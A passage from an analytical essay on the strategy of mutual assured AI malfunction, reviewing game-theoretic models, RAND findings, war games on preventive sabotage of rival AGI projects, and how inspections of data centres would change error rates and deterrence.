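A slow transition would give a rival time to check its intelligence, bargain and try small attacks first. If the transition took days, as in the fastest scenarios Arnold considers, the rival might notice only afterwards. Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side attacks early because it expects the other to. Mazarr adds that a state that reached superintelligence before it was attacked could block the attack.

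Israel struck first in 1967 and waited in 1973, but both times it already had aircraft, targets and plans. A government that had never prepared to attack a data centre would be more likely to miss its chance. Hendrycks and Khoja think cyber commands already prepare such attacks routinely. This is plausible for hacking but less so for missile strikes on another great power.

### Models and war games

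Few formal models include sabotage. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, starts with a model in which the United States and China each choose a strategy once. Cooperation brings the most economic growth, but each country does better by sabotaging its rival, whatever the rival does, so both sabotage. Adding powerful new weapons, repeated rounds or preemptive strikes to the model makes the contest less stable, while adding shared dangers, such as losing control of AI, can make cooperation possible.

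The first result follows from assuming a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by not cooperating, whatever the other does. If retaliation were severe enough, sabotage would no longer be the better choice. The model also predicts that sabotage will occur, whereas MAIM's supporters hope the threat alone will be enough.

Two other models leave out sabotage. *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) has two equally informed countries choose between normal and accelerated development, and assumes that exactly one will build AGI. Both countries tend to accelerate when the advantage of being first exceeds the perceived risk. When the risk is greater, they may still race, but cooperation becomes more stable. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) gives two states a choice between racing and pausing, and calculates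 how great the downsides of racing must be before pausing serves their interests. The leading state may be willing to pause while it is ahead, but the trailing state is tempted to cut corners. These models help explain when a government might give up a project voluntarily, but they can't show whether a threat of sabotage would make it do so.

A RAND study by Burdette and Demelash, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, uses a framework of political and military pressures instead of a game-theoretic model. It finds that war over AGI is unlikely, but more likely when a state is trying to preserve a monopoly than to prevent one. The nuclear record fits this well. Israel, the only nuclear-armed state in its region, carried out the raids on Iraq and Syria and began the 2025 attack on Iran. MAIM predicts that the state that is behind will attack the leader, and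 there is much less precedent for that.

Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, infers from the study that warning leaders how powerful AI could become might increase the danger of war, because leaders who understand this may be more willing to fight over it.

In war games, sabotage is common but seldom decisive. Abecassis describes exercises in which the United States and China repeatedly sabotaged each other in secret, and AI progress slowed but continued. Even physical strikes did not stop it in the games he had seen, though he cautions that his sample is small. According to Axios, the developers of the game Intelligence Rising found that governments falling behind sometimes turned to military action. Players risk nothing by ordering a strike, so these games are probably better evidence of which options people think of than of how often real leaders would choose them.

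### What inspection could change

Hendrycks and Khoja want states to verify where chips are and to inspect data centres with the help of AI. Arnold objects that some of the necessary tools do not exist yet and may arrive too late. Even good tools would reduce some errors more than others.

In the earlier invented example, 100 of 1,000 suspected projects are dangerous, and intelligence flags 80 of those along with 180 harmless ones. If inspectors then visit only the flagged projects and judge 90% of each kind correctly, independently of the first assessment, 72 dangerous and 18 harmless projects stay on the list. The dangerous share of the list rises from 31% to 80%. But the inspectors also clear eight dangerous projects by mistake, which raises the number missed from 20 to 28.

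Inspecting all 1,000 projects and relying only on the inspectors' findings would cut the number missed to 10, but would flag 90 harmless projects. Inspecting suspected sites is therefore the best way to prevent mistaken attacks, but finding hidden projects requires routine inspections everywhere.

| Error | Likely effect of inspection |
|---|---|
| False positive about the danger | Falls sharply if rivals trust the inspectors |
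| False negative about the danger | Falls if inspectors can visit unsuspected sites, but may rise if they see only what the target declares |
| False positive about the threat | Falls if a project that passes inspection can expect to be left alone |
| False negative about the threat | Falls if a failed inspection brings a response agreed in advance |

Inspections of AI projects may have to be very reliable to deter cheating. In the simplified version of Debs and Monteiro's model, inspectors needed to catch just over 40% of secret projects to make building unattractive. If the prize for success rises from 50 to 1,000 and nothing else changes, they need to catch about 94%. Inspectors who missed one project in ten would then fail to deter cheating, though they would still prevent many mistaken attacks.

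Protection against sabotage makes this harder. Barnett and Scher argue that a standoff is stable only if each side can see and sabotage the other's projects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, warn that if projects became very resistant to hacking and covert sabotage, only the threat of missiles would remain. Delaney therefore lists leaving some weaknesses in place as an option for anyone who wants MAIM to work.

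Mazarr prefers promises of restraint and an AI industry that can survive attacks. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) share this preference in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*. Spare capacity would reduce the benefit of striking first and would not require hiding anything. But Mazarr also recommends concealing parts of the AI system, which could make a rival more likely to imagine a secret project. Governments that harden their data centres would do better to let inspectors in at the same time.

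An attack can also end inspections when they are most needed, as happened in Iran after the attack of June 2025. A government that sabotaged an AI project could likewise lose access to the surviving computers and copied models, and would then have to decide whether to attack again with less information than it had before the first attack.
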